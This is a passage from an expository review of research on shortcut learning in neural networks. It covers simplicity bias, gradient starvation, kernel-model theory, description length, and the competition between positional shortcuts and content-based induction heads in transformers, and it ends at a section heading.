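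### How gradient descent breaks a tie

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose we code A and X as +1, B and Y as −1, "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. A model then computes a weighted sum of four terms: a constant, the first letter, the second letter, and their product. The intended rule, "A and X", requires all four terms, with a weight of −½ on the constant and ½ on each of the others.

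In both training examples, however, the constant is 1 and the product is +1. AX pushes the weights of these two terms up and BY pushes them down by the same amount, so gradient descent starting from zero never moves them. It puts a weight of ½ on each letter and stops there because the training error is zero. For BX, the contributions of the two letters cancel and the output is 0, which is neither yes nor no.

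Now suppose the second letter is twice as strong in the input, so that X is +2 and Y is −2. Its weight grows twice as fast, and each unit of that weight adds twice as much to the output. After training, the second letter therefore supplies four-fifths of the output and the first letter one-fifth. The output for BX is now 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, a yes. The model has learned the shortcut "X", although the intended rule fits every training example equally well.

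In this model, gradient descent from zero always ends at the weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit the examples. When the letters have equal strength, that sum is ½, compared with 1 for the intended rule. This could be described as a bias toward simple solutions or as learning from the strongest signal. The two descriptions are equivalent here, but in larger networks the simplest solution can differ from the one that relies on the strongest signal.

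### Simple by what measure?

The first explanation is simplicity bias, and its best-known version is a 2020 paper by Harshay Shah and colleagues. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) summarises that paper's claim as follows: networks converge to the simplest function consistent with the training data, and this function is the shortcut when the data contain a misleading correlation. The bias may exist even before training. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites evidence that a disproportionate share of a network's possible weight settings produce simple functions.

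*Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a "simple" feature. Some call a feature simple if it varies slowly across the input, while others call it simple if a linear formula can extract it from the untrained network. If "simple" only means "what networks tend to learn", then explaining shortcuts by their simplicity is circular.

There is decent evidence that networks tend to learn simple features first. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) extracted a large set of features from a trained image classifier and found that simple ones dominated early in training, while complex ones emerged gradually and tended to matter less. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reviews work finding that transformers typically learn low-order interactions between inputs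 before higher-order ones, much as recurrent networks learn short histories before long ones. But order alone doesn't explain why a shortcut survives to the end of training, since a feature learned late could still replace it.

### Easy features against reliable ones

Experiments can avoid the circularity by varying a feature's predictivity and availability separately. Predictivity is the share of examples in which the feature matches the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature.

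*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) tested an easy feature against a hard one. A linear formula could read the easy feature from the input, whereas the hard one depended on a combination of inputs, none of which predicted the label by itself. The hard feature's predictivity was always 0.9, while the easy feature's varied. The network used the hard feature when the easy one predicted poorly, but used the easy one when its predictivity was 0.8. Availability therefore matters even when the features are not equally predictive, since the network used the easy feature when the hard one would have been more accurate.

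*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found something similar with photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. The bird had a predictivity of 0.99. As the researchers made the background more predictive, the classifiers did worse on birds with the wrong background, and the effect was much larger than in an ideal statistical classifier given the same data. Predictivity couldn't explain the difference, so the researchers concluded that the background was more available than the bird.

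Why would an available feature win? Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked this out for linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers. They split the output into independent directions, each with a number λ that sets how fast the network learns it. After training for a time *t* at learning rate η, the unlearned share of a direction is

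e^(−ηλ*t*)

If λ is ten times larger for the shortcut than for another feature, by the time the network has learned 99% of the shortcut, it has learned only 37% of the other feature. A feature shared by most of the training examples, such as water behind water birds, tends to have a large λ.

If that were all, longer training would cure the problem. Lim and colleagues show that it doesn't, because the fully trained network still weights the features unequally. In the simplest case, the examples form separate clusters in unrelated directions. If a fraction π of the examples lies in a cluster whose centre is at distance *d* from zero, and the examples scatter around their centres with variance σ², the size of the final weight is

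π*d* / (σ² + π*d*²)

When *d* and σ² are both 1, a cluster with 95% of the examples gets a weight of 0.49 and one with 5% gets 0.05. When σ² is 0.001, the weights are nearly equal, at about 1.00 and 0.98. The imbalance in weights therefore depends on how much the examples vary within each cluster as well as on each cluster's share of the examples.

Lim and colleagues show that a shortcut can still dominate when a penalty controls the distance between the category boundary and the nearest examples. Gradient descent's tendency to maximize this distance, which earlier work had blamed for shortcuts, therefore cannot be the only cause. Their proofs cover linear networks, but they report the same pattern in experiments with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier.

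### When the shortcut uses up the error

The third explanation, gradient starvation, applies after a network has learned the shortcut. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) describes it as one predictive feature inhibiting the learning of another. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the error signal from an example is proportional to the probability the network gives to wrong answers. In a yes/no task, that probability starts at about 0.5. Once the shortcut has reduced it to 0.01, every other feature receives one-fiftieth of the original signal from that example, however useful the feature is.

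*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) measured this in networks that combine several kinds of data about linked items, including images. When all the data shared one loss, the gradient reaching the image part rose briefly and then collapsed, because the dominant kind of data had already removed most of the error. Adding a separate loss that the dominant data could not reduce kept the image part learning. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the images were a weaker source of information rather than the input that an intended rule depended on.

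*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) uses "starvation" for a different process, in which the loss curves much more steeply along directions related to grammar than along those related to meaning, so each training step mostly improves the grammar. This is closer to the difference in speed that Lim and colleagues analysed. The distinction matters in practice because longer training helps a feature that is learned slowly but does little for one whose error signal has gone.

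Gradient starvation is a good explanation when the pairing is one-to-one, since the shortcut gives the right answer for every example. It is less convincing for mixtures such as 70/10/10/10. A network that answers from the second letter gets every BX pair wrong, so those pairs keep producing a strong error signal. To keep using the shortcut, the network has to handle these exceptions some other way, such as by memorising them.

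### Models that can only add up what they have seen

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, developed a theory that covers both the shortcut and the memorising. It applies exactly to kernel models, which answer a new input by comparing it with all the training inputs. Each training input *x*ᵢ has a number *a*ᵢ, set by training, and the output is

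*f*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ × similarity(*x*, *x*ᵢ)

A network's measure of similarity between inputs is fixed before training if gradient descent adjusts only the last layer. It stays nearly fixed in very wide networks, and in those with large initial weights, even when training adjusts every layer.

Lippl and Stachenfeld consider inputs made of components, like the two letters in AX, and assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. Their main result comes from grouping the training inputs by what they share with a new input. Those that share only its first letter contribute an amount to the model's prediction that depends only on that letter, and those that share a combination of components contribute an amount that depends only on that combination. A combination that never occurred in training contributes nothing, because no training input shares it.

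For an input with components *z*₁ and *z*₂, the output on a training example is therefore

*f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂) + *f*₁₂(*z*₁, *z*₂)

while the output for a new pair of familiar components is only

*f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂)

The pair term *f*₁₂ lets the model fit any training set, but it doesn't help with new pairs. With three or more components, the model can also add up values for partial combinations it saw in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity.

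Such a model cannot learn some rules. For example, if A belongs with B and B belongs with C, then A belongs with C, but a sum of one value per item cannot express whether two items belong to the same group. The model can learn the training pairs perfectly and still fail on every kind of new pair that requires this inference. Networks that change their internal features during training can learn such rules, and Lippl and Stachenfeld give an example of one that does.

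### Memorization leak

Even when a sum can express the intended rule, the model may not learn it. Suppose a model is trained to add numbers from −4 to 4, represented as arbitrary symbols, and the training set is all pairs that include 0. Ideally, the model would learn a value for each symbol and add the two values. But of all the weights that fit the training data, gradient descent finds those with the smallest sum of squares. This usually means spreading each answer over many weights, so part of it ends up in the pair term. That part is missing for a new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak.

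They calculated its size. Let *S* be the share of the model's representation that encodes each single component, with the remaining 1 − 2*S* encoding the pair, and let *p* be the number of symbols that appear with every partner in training. If the numbers in the task and these *p* numbers each average zero, the model's answer to a new sum is the correct answer multiplied by

*m* = *pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*)

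With *S* = 0.4 and only 0 as a universal partner, *m* is two-thirds, so the model's answer to 3 + 4 is about 4.7. With two universal partners, *m* rises to 0.8, and with four it rises to 0.89. The model gets every training sum right in all three cases.

Deep networks trained on pairs of images also gave answers that were too small but roughly proportional to the correct ones. The answers improved when more symbols had appeared with every partner, as the formula predicts. They also improved when the two images were farther apart, which made the networks represent them less as a unit. The theory did not predict the exact size of the error in these networks, whose internal features changed during training.

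### When the context casts the deciding vote

The other failure, shortcut bias, appears in a task with a context and two features. Feature 1 determines the category in context 1, and feature 2 determines it in context 2. Each feature has six possible values, three that indicate category 1 and three that indicate category 2. In the hardest version, called CD-3, the training set omits every case in which feature 1 indicates category 2 and feature 2 indicates category 1. That removes 9 of the 36 feature combinations in each context.

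The table shows the right answer for each kind of case and the answers two wrong rules would give. "Context alone" always gives category 1 in context 1 and category 2 in context 2. "Majority vote" gives one vote to the context and one to each of the two features.

| Case | Feature 1 indicates | Feature 2 indicates | Context | Right answer | Context alone | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
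| Training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Training | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Training | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Training | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Left out | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Left out | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Context alone gives the right answer in four of the six training cases, or two-thirds of the time if the cases are equally common, but it gives the wrong answer in both left-out cases. The majority vote is even more misleading, because it is right in every training case and wrong in both left-out ones. The two features disagree in the left-out cases, so the majority vote gives the same wrong answer as context alone.

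A kernel model could solve this task. The training data include every context with every value of each feature, so the model could learn a weight for each context-feature pair and add these weights up for new cases. Whether it does so depends on how strongly it represents pairs of components compared with single ones. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's calculations, every model scored either 100% or 0% on the left-out cases. On CD-3, only models that represented pairs strongly succeeded, and how strongly they did so depended on the network's depth and nonlinear function. The models that failed put large weights on the context and on the full combination of all three components, which let them memorise the training cases where the context predicted the wrong answer.

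Two easier versions restore some of the missing cases. CD-2 leaves out only 4 of the 36 feature combinations, so context alone is right in 56% of the training cases. The majority vote no longer fits the training data either, since it gets 10 of every 64 cases wrong. CD-1 leaves out a single combination, which lowers the accuracy of context alone to 51%. A much wider range of models succeeded on these versions.

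Lippl and Stachenfeld then gave the task to deep networks, replacing the symbols with images. They trained convolutional networks on 30,000 examples made from handwritten digits, and residual networks and vision transformers on 40,000 examples made from small photographs, with ten random assignments of images to symbols. The networks scored above chance (50%) on the left-out cases of CD-1 and CD-2 and below chance on those of CD-3. Below-chance accuracy is much more informative than chance accuracy, because merely failing to learn the rule would not explain why a network was wrong most of the time.

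In most settings, sums of the kind the theory describes accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the convolutional networks' outputs. When the digits were close together, the fit was worse and accuracy on CD-3 rose back to 50%, as the context carried less weight. A kernel theory can therefore predict which way a deep network will fail, but not its exact accuracy.

### Shortcuts as shorter descriptions

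Another line of work makes "simple" precise by counting bits. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest total message, counting both the description of the model and the corrections needed to recover the right answers. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the expected cost of a model, apart from a constant, as

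cost of describing the model + *N* × extra bits per example

where *N* is the number of training examples. A shortcut is cheap to describe but costs more per example, so the intended rule wins only when *N* is large enough to repay its longer description.

In the letter task, ignoring the context takes extra bits per example, equal to the conditional mutual information. Suppose the rule "A and X" takes 20 bits more to describe than the shortcut "X". In the 70/10/10/10 mixture, using the context saves 0.43 bits per example, so the rule becomes the better choice after about 47 examples. If BX made up only 1% of the examples and AX 79%, the saving would be 0.08 bits, and the rule would become better after about 260 examples. With one-to-one pairing, the context saves nothing, so the shortcut remains the better choice however much data there is.

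More data can also do harm in this account. If the images contain a complicated, unreliable clue to where they came from, learning it may not shorten the total description of a small dataset, but it will shorten that of a large one. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on handwritten digits with an added colour, which was an easy shortcut, and watermarks, which a network had to memorise. They report that networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor would. A designer can't work out the length of a description from the task alone, because it also depends on the learning algorithm, which may have built-in knowledge that makes some functions shorter to describe.

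*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended one on every training input and has a shorter description. Suppose a network must accept strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and its training set contains every string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. Listing those two strings may be shorter than describing how to compare the counts. If so, a learner that picks the shortest description would reject 000111. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it requires the shortcut to be shorter. For example, "A or X" is a wrong rule that fits AX and BY, but it need not be shorter than the intended rule, "A and X".

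Yang and colleagues compared two ways of training the same six-layer transformer to evaluate nested expressions, such as doubling 2, squaring the result and adding 1. One model's context contained the whole written record of the calculation. The other, a recursive model, opened a fresh context for each subproblem, containing only that subproblem. The correct next step depended only on the current subproblem, so the rest of the record was unnecessary.

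Suppose a model trained on full records learns a rule shorter than any rule that fits using the subproblem alone. The model will then provably fail on some subproblem it handled correctly in training when that subproblem appears without the rest of its record. Otherwise, its rule would fit using the subproblem alone and be shorter than the shortest rule that does, which is a contradiction.

The researchers planted signals in the record that matched the final answer during training, such as an intermediate value equal to that answer. Across six kinds of signal, the full-record model scored at least 99.7% when the signal matched the answer. When the researchers broke this match, the model's accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and 69.7% to 99.3% of its answers followed the planted signal. The recursive model had no access to the signals and scored 86.0% to 99.7%.

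These results clearly show that the full-record model took shortcuts. They are weaker evidence that it did so because the shortcuts had short descriptions, since a value that the network can copy is also highly available and quick to learn. No experiment here separates those explanations. The comparison does establish that two models can receive the same calculations and correct answers, yet learn different rules because one has access to more of the record.

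### Different networks from the same data

Networks with the same design and task can learn different solutions when their initial weights differ. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, started with a network of two units and four trainable weights, which had to move from one given state to another in a fixed time. They trained it 10,000 times, changing only the random initial weights. Some of the trained networks settled near the target, some circled past it repeatedly, and others passed through it once and faded to zero.

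Researchers trained 400 recurrent networks, with 20 to 50 units each, on each of three neuroscience tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses and must respond after a further delay equal to the interval between them. Four types of solution accounted for 93% of the networks. Some networks begin a countdown at the first pulse and use the second pulse to move it to an earlier point. They time all the training intervals correctly, but if the second pulse never comes, they respond anyway. This shortcut worked in training because the second pulse always arrived within 50 steps. Other networks performed just as well in training but did not respond when the second pulse was missing.

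Architecture changed how common each solution was. One type of solution never appeared among the 400 plain recurrent networks but was the most common among networks with GRUs, a kind of gated unit related to LSTM. Learning rate can have a similar effect, as Kurtkaya and colleagues found with the memory mechanisms described earlier.

On other tasks, the networks hardly differ in the solutions they learn. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks, using ten random seeds at each of four scales of initial weights, to add up one of two noisy signals, with a context cue indicating which one. Every network found the same kind of solution, in which the running total sits at a nearly stable point along a line.

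The task had other solutions, so forty identical outcomes would have been poor evidence that it permits only one. When the researchers penalised a new network for having internal activity that a linear formula could use to predict an earlier network's, the new network learned to keep the total in oscillating activity instead. Such alternatives usually did slightly worse under the training conditions, but some did better with heavy noise or when the task required longer memory.

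Turner and colleagues conjecture that the contrast arises because adding up a signal requires a correct output at every moment, which constrains the network throughout, while their timing tasks require an informative output only at the end.

What a network learns therefore depends on more than its training data. The data determine which rules fit and how much loss the others leave, but architecture, visible input and initial weights can all influence which of the fitting rules the network learns. How much influence they have depends on the data. On CD-3, changing the depth or nonlinear function could move a kernel model from 0% to 100%. Restoring five of the nine missing feature combinations made most of those differences irrelevant. If a training set still permits a shortcut, a conflict test on a single trained network is not enough, because a network from the next run may learn something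 else.

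## How much variety makes a transformer copy by content instead of position?

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer keeps every earlier token (a word, part of a word or other symbol) available, so it has to find the right one. It can search by position, as in "the fifth token", or by content, as in "the token after the last X". If the training examples always put the answer in a predictable place, both methods work, and they give different answers only when the layout changes.

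The best-known way to search by content is the induction head. Given A B C A B, a transformer with an induction head finds the earlier B, sees that C followed it and predicts C. This usually takes two attention layers. The first adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position holding C also records that it comes after B. A later layer, working at the final B, gives a high score to any position that comes after a B and copies the token there. This works however far apart the two B's are, and it contributes to in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in the current input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes models that got no benefit from the earlier A B at first, then abruptly began to use it after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

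### A positional rule that is never wrong in training

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies how training data determine whether a transformer learns to copy by content or by position. Each sequence contains, in order, filler tokens, a trigger token, the answer, more filler, and the trigger again. The model must then output the token that followed the first trigger.

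In the training sequences, both stretches of filler have the same length, ℓ. If ℓ is 3, the trigger is at position 4, the answer at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9. In general, the second trigger is at position *T* = 2ℓ + 3 and the answer is at (*T* + 1)/2, halfway along. A model can therefore reach 100% training accuracy by copying the token at the halfway point, without checking what the trigger is or where it appeared before.

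The positional shortcut stays perfect when training mixes different values of ℓ, because the answer is still halfway along every sequence. In the letter task, adding BX worked because it made the shortcut "X" wrong. Varying ℓ never makes the positional shortcut wrong, so it can only affect which of two perfect solutions gradient descent reaches.

The conflict test uses sequences with different numbers of filler tokens before the two triggers. With two before the first trigger and ten before the second, the answer is at position 4, but the halfway point is position 8.

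### How one training step writes both rules into the same weights

Kawata and colleagues analysed a single attention layer. Each token enters it as three lists of numbers, which record the token's position, its identity and the identity of the token before it. Each list has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. The attention score of an earlier position *t*, seen from the last position *T*, is

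score(*t*) = *x*ₜᵀ *W* *x*_T

where *x*ₜ and *x*_T are the combined lists for the two positions and *W* is a matrix of trainable weights. Since the lists contain only ones and zeros, *W* is in effect a table of links. Each entry connects one feature of the last token to one feature of an earlier token, and the score adds up the entries that apply.

Training then takes place in three stages:

1. All weights start at zero, so every position has the same score and receives 1/*T* of the attention.
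2. One step of gradient descent adjusts the weights that turn the attended information into an output. The answer always appears somewhere in the sequence, so the layer learns, weakly, to output the tokens it attends to.
3. One step adjusts *W*. More attention to the answer's position would now reduce the loss, so the step strengthens the links from the features of the last token to the features of that position.

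When ℓ is 3, the last token is the trigger and is at position 9. The answer is at position 5, after an earlier copy of the trigger. The answer's identity varies between sequences, so links to it stay weak. The step therefore writes two links into *W* at once. One is from position 9 to position 5, which is the positional shortcut. The other is from the trigger to any token that comes after the same trigger, which is an induction head. Both links have a strength proportional to 1/*T*, because each position started with that share of the attention.

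Varying ℓ spreads the positional signal over many separate links, since a filler length of 3 links position 9 to position 5, a length of 4 links position 11 to position 6, and so on. The content link is the same at every length, so its contributions add up.

The number of triggers has the opposite effect. Each trigger needs its own content link, and only sequences with that trigger strengthen it, whereas every sequence of a given length strengthens the same positional link. With two equally common triggers and ℓ fixed at 3, the positional link has strength 1/9, or 0.11, and each content link has half that, about 0.06. If lengths 3 to 8 are equally common instead, the strongest positional link drops to 0.02 and each content link is about 0.04, twice as strong.

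### The max-sum ratio and its threshold

Kawata and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure of variety. If *q*_ℓ is the share of training sequences with filler length ℓ, the max-sum ratio is

*R* = (largest value of *q*_ℓ/ℓ) ÷ (sum of *q*_ℓ/ℓ over all lengths)

The top of the fraction represents the strongest positional link and the bottom represents the accumulated content signal. (The exact weights are 1/(2ℓ + 3), but using 1/ℓ instead changes the ratio by no more than a constant factor.) With one fixed length, *R* is 1. For lengths 3 to 8 in equal proportion, it is

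(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) ≈ 0.27

Longer fillers lower the ratio even if the number of different lengths stays the same. For lengths 10 to 15, *R* is 0.20. The shortest length dominates less because a filler of 10 counts only one and a half times as much as a filler of 15, while a filler of 3 counts more than two and a half times as much as a filler of 8.

The main theorem assumes unlimited training data and gives two thresholds for *R*, both inversely proportional to the number of triggers. Below the lower threshold, the trained model copies correctly for every combination of filler lengths that fits in the input. Above the upper one, it fails on at least some sequences. In the proof's example of a failure, all the filler is one repeated token, and the model attends to the halfway point and outputs that token.

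The number of triggers appears in the denominator because each content link draws its strength from only its share of the sequences. Doubling the number of triggers therefore halves the largest ratio at which the model can still copy by content. More filler lengths favor the induction head, but more triggers favor the shortcut, even though both would make a dataset look more diverse.

A modest difference in link strength decides the outcome so completely because the theorem assumes a large training step for *W*, which makes the scores large. Attention converts scores into weights exponentially, so nearly all the weight goes to the position with the highest score. The theorem doesn't give the constants in the thresholds, so a designer can't tell from a dataset's *R* which side of them it falls on.

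A second theorem extends the result to finite training sets, provided they are large enough. When all filler lengths are equally common, the number of examples it requires for the step on *W* grows in proportion to the number of lengths.

### The cheapest training set

Longer fillers also slow training, because attention compares every position with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Kawata and colleagues looked for the mixture of lengths that minimises the average of ℓ² while keeping *R* at or below 1 divided by the number of triggers. The best mixture uses as many lengths as there are triggers, starting from the shortest, and gives each length a share proportional to its size.

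For four triggers, *R* must be at most 0.25. The solution is to use lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the sequences, respectively. Dividing each share by its length gives 0.1, so no positional link is stronger than the others and *R* is exactly 0.25. The same calculation for other mixtures shows how much the proportions matter.

| Filler lengths in training | Max-sum ratio | Average squared length |
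|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 1 | 9 |
| 3 to 8, equal shares | 0.27 | 33 |
| 10 to 15, equal shares | 0.20 | 159 |
| 1 to 31, equal shares | 0.25 | 336 |
| 3 to 10, equal shares | 0.23 | 48 |
| 1 to 4, shares 1:2:3:4 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 4 to 7, shares 4:5:6:7 | 0.25 | 34 |

A mixture with equal shares of each length from 1 up must extend to length 31 to meet the limit, and it takes over 30 times as much compute as the best mixture.

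The recommendation needs some caution because the proof of the threshold assumes that every filler has at least four tokens. Most of the mixture that uses the least compute has shorter fillers. The last row of the table applies the same principle to lengths the proof covers, but requires more than three times as much compute. Another limitation is that the calculation minimises compute per sequence and ignores how many sequences training needs.

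### Two characteristic errors

Kawata and colleagues trained the one-layer model on 8,192 sequences, trying every range of filler lengths between 3 and 15. For each range, they tested it on 1,024 sequences with unequal fillers. The total length stayed within the training range and only the first trigger's position changed, so unfamiliar sequence lengths can't explain the failures.

As the theory predicts, accuracy generally rose with the length of the longest filler in training, and the model needed a wider range of filler lengths to succeed when there were more triggers.

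The theory also predicts which wrong token the model will output. One error is to copy from the halfway point, as the positional shortcut would, and this was most common when the range of training lengths was narrow. The other is to copy from the answer's position in the shortest training sequences, wherever the second trigger is. This can happen because the training step also links the trigger to the positions where answers appeared, and the shortest sequences create the strongest links. For a model trained on lengths 3 to 8 and tested with fillers of two and ten tokens, the right answer is at position 4, the halfway error copies position 8, and the shortest-sequence error copies position 5.

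Both errors became rarer as the maximum filler length increased. The counts slightly overstate how often the model used a shortcut, because they include cases where the wrong position happened to hold the right token. They are still better evidence for the mechanism than accuracy alone, because a model that had failed to learn the task would be unlikely to favor these two positions.

A more realistic model, with three layers trained together using AdamW, showed a similar pattern. Its training data contained 32,768 sequences with a single trigger, and the maximum filler length went as high as 40 tokens. As variety increased, accuracy on unequal fillers again rose and positional errors fell, but less sharply than in the one-layer model. The researchers stopped training once accuracy on new sequences of the familiar kind passed 90%, so the experiment doesn't show whether longer training would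 have strengthened the induction head or the shortcut.

### What the one-layer theory leaves out

The one-layer model receives the previous token's identity as part of its input, so it doesn't have to learn to find that token, which is half of what an induction head must learn. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studied that half separately by training a single attention layer to output, at each position, the token just before it. With few training sequences, the layer attended equally to every position. At about 300 sequences, the loss dropped suddenly as attention to the previous position emerged, and by 800 the pattern was sharp. With linear instead of exponential weighting in attention, the same pattern developed gradually.

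This adds a condition that the max-sum ratio doesn't include. A deeper transformer has no content link to strengthen until it learns to record previous tokens, but it can use the positional shortcut from the start. A training set with enough variety in its filler lengths could therefore still produce the shortcut if the set is too small. A model can overcome this obstacle, since the three-layer model learned to copy by content without receiving the previous token.

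The theory also takes only one step per weight matrix, so it describes which solution is favoured early in training. Ordinary training continues for many steps and can reverse that early advantage if the training set contains exceptions. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports such reversals in small transformers. On a task where attending to a fixed position was a shortcut, the larger model learned a rule that generalised in 77% of the runs with heavily imbalanced data. The paper explains that the model learns the shortcut quickly and fully, and the error on the examples the shortcut gets wrong then displaces it. Equal fillers leave no such examples, because the halfway rule is always right.

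One remedy is to train on sequences with unequal fillers, which is crossed pairing because the same final position then goes with several answer positions. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) includes a task like this. The model must output the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and no positional rule fits. Two-layer transformers learned the task and reached accuracies of up to 0.84 on longer sequences. Training data that rules out the shortcut works more reliably than data that only dilutes it, but 0.84 is still well short of perfect copying.

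A repeated word in natural text often has a different successor the second time, whereas the pairs in the trigger task always repeat. *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads* finds that how often word pairs repeat, and how reliably, strongly affects whether induction heads form. In language models, their formation doesn't seem to depend on a few special examples. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced the training samples that contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training, although the heads appeared suddenly. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples during the critical window.

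Belz et al. (2025) mixed short copying exercises into the training text of language models with 130 million to 1 billion weights. The exercises reliably increased induction-head activity but did not consistently improve the models' ability to learn from a few examples in the prompt.

### Relative positions change the shortcut

Kawata and colleagues used absolute positions, which encode positions 9 and 10 as unrelated features. Many current language models instead use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to each token's position. The positional part of a score then depends only on the distance between two tokens. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) notes that earlier theories of induction heads neglected RoPE's role.

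Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, compared rotary and learned absolute position encodings on a task where position is the intended rule: copy the token a fixed number of places back. They trained one-layer models on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. When copying from one place back, both models were perfect at those lengths. At 48 tokens, the rotary model still scored 83%, while the absolute model was near chance. The absolute model had a separate set of weights for each position, and those for positions beyond 16 were untrained. The rotary model's rule still worked because a distance of one place is the same anywhere in a sequence. Its accuracy fell because a longer sequence has more positions competing for attention.

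Relative positions help a positional rule generalise whether or not it is the intended rule. In the trigger task, the answer is always ℓ + 1 places before the second trigger, so with a filler length of ℓ = 3, a rotary model could learn to copy from four places back. It would then apply this wrong rule to sequences of every length.

Varying the filler length should work better against this shortcut than against the absolute one. No single distance is right for several filler lengths, so the variety would make the shortcut wrong on most training sequences rather than just weaken it. This argument applies to a single attention layer. With more layers, a model could work out the sequence's length and then find the halfway point. Kawata and colleagues leave relative positions to future work, and Singh and colleagues leave full induction heads to future work, so neither paper tests this prediction.

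*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) comes closer to testing this, using a task in which models look up stored items by content. When the layout shifted during training, attention with learned absolute positions fell to about 5% accuracy in all seven runs. Attention with rotary positions passed 80% in six of ten runs under one training schedule and seven of ten under another. Whether a model learns a content rule can therefore depend on how it represents position, even when position isn't supposed to matter.

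### When matching content is the shortcut

In exact copying, position is instead the rule and content is the shortcut. To reproduce a string of zeros and ones, a model should copy the *k*th symbol of the input as the *k*th symbol of its output. It could also find the last few symbols it has written in the input and copy the symbol that comes next, much as an induction head does. This works unless that sequence occurs twice in the input with different symbols after it.

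Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, gave such strings to three leading models of mid-2026: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All three failed on a substantial share of inputs that were well within their limits. In one test, the researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped some of the symbols at random. The models copied less accurately when fewer flips left more of the repetition intact. Accuracy also fell as strings got longer, so the researchers conjecture that the models use a mixture of content matching and position.

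Their experiments with small transformers show how the training data affect this mixture. Models trained on strings of up to 100 symbols, with each of two symbols equally likely, copied new strings of that kind perfectly but did poorly when one symbol was much more common than the other. Copying by content rarely fails on the balanced strings, because there is only about a 3% chance that any stretch of 16 symbols occurs twice in a string of 100, but unbalanced strings repeat themselves constantly. Models trained on strings with varying degrees of imbalance copied every kind of string tested almost perfectly, as long as the length was familiar. With standard position encodings, they still failed on longer strings.

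The researchers also proved that one attention layer with relative positions cannot copy every binary string of up to five symbols. The symbol to copy is always one string-length back, plus or minus a constant, so no fixed distance works for all strings. Two layers with rotary positions can copy them all, which suggests that training steers deeper models away from a positional rule they could represent.

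A positional rule can also fail beyond the range where it was tested. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) trained two-layer transformers with a positional code built from cycles of 5, 7, 11 and 13 steps. The code repeats after 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 positions. The models had perfect accuracy at every tested length up to 2,000, the longest in training. At length 5,008, accuracy on random strings fell to 0.35%.

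*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) finds that larger language models also combine position and content when they retrieve facts from a prompt. In one example of retrieval by position, a model reads several groups of related items, and the correct answer is "tea", from the fourth group. When the researchers changed the model's internal record of the group's position from fourth to second, it answered "jam", from the second group.

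Wen and colleagues addressed this by changing how the model represents position. They gave each token a row and a column, starting a new row at every line break, so that a symbol and its copy on the next line always share a column. A one-layer transformer with this encoding, trained only on strings of up to 100 symbols, perfectly copied strings more than 1,000 times that length.

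## What happens when the same item has different labels in different contexts?

A model that copies a string needs only its current input. In other tasks, the model can also answer from associations it stored during training, which may disagree with the input. Suppose a transformer sees several pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a number, and must then give the number for one more picture, called the query. The query is the cue, and the earlier pairs are the context. If the query's character always had the number 24 in training, the model can recall 24 from its weights, which is called in-weights learning. Or it can find the character among the earlier pictures and copy the number that follows it, much as an induction head does. This is called in-context learning.

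As long as every character keeps its number, both methods give the right answer. The query alone determines the label, so the context adds no information. The methods give different answers only when a character appears with a new number.

### One network, two tests

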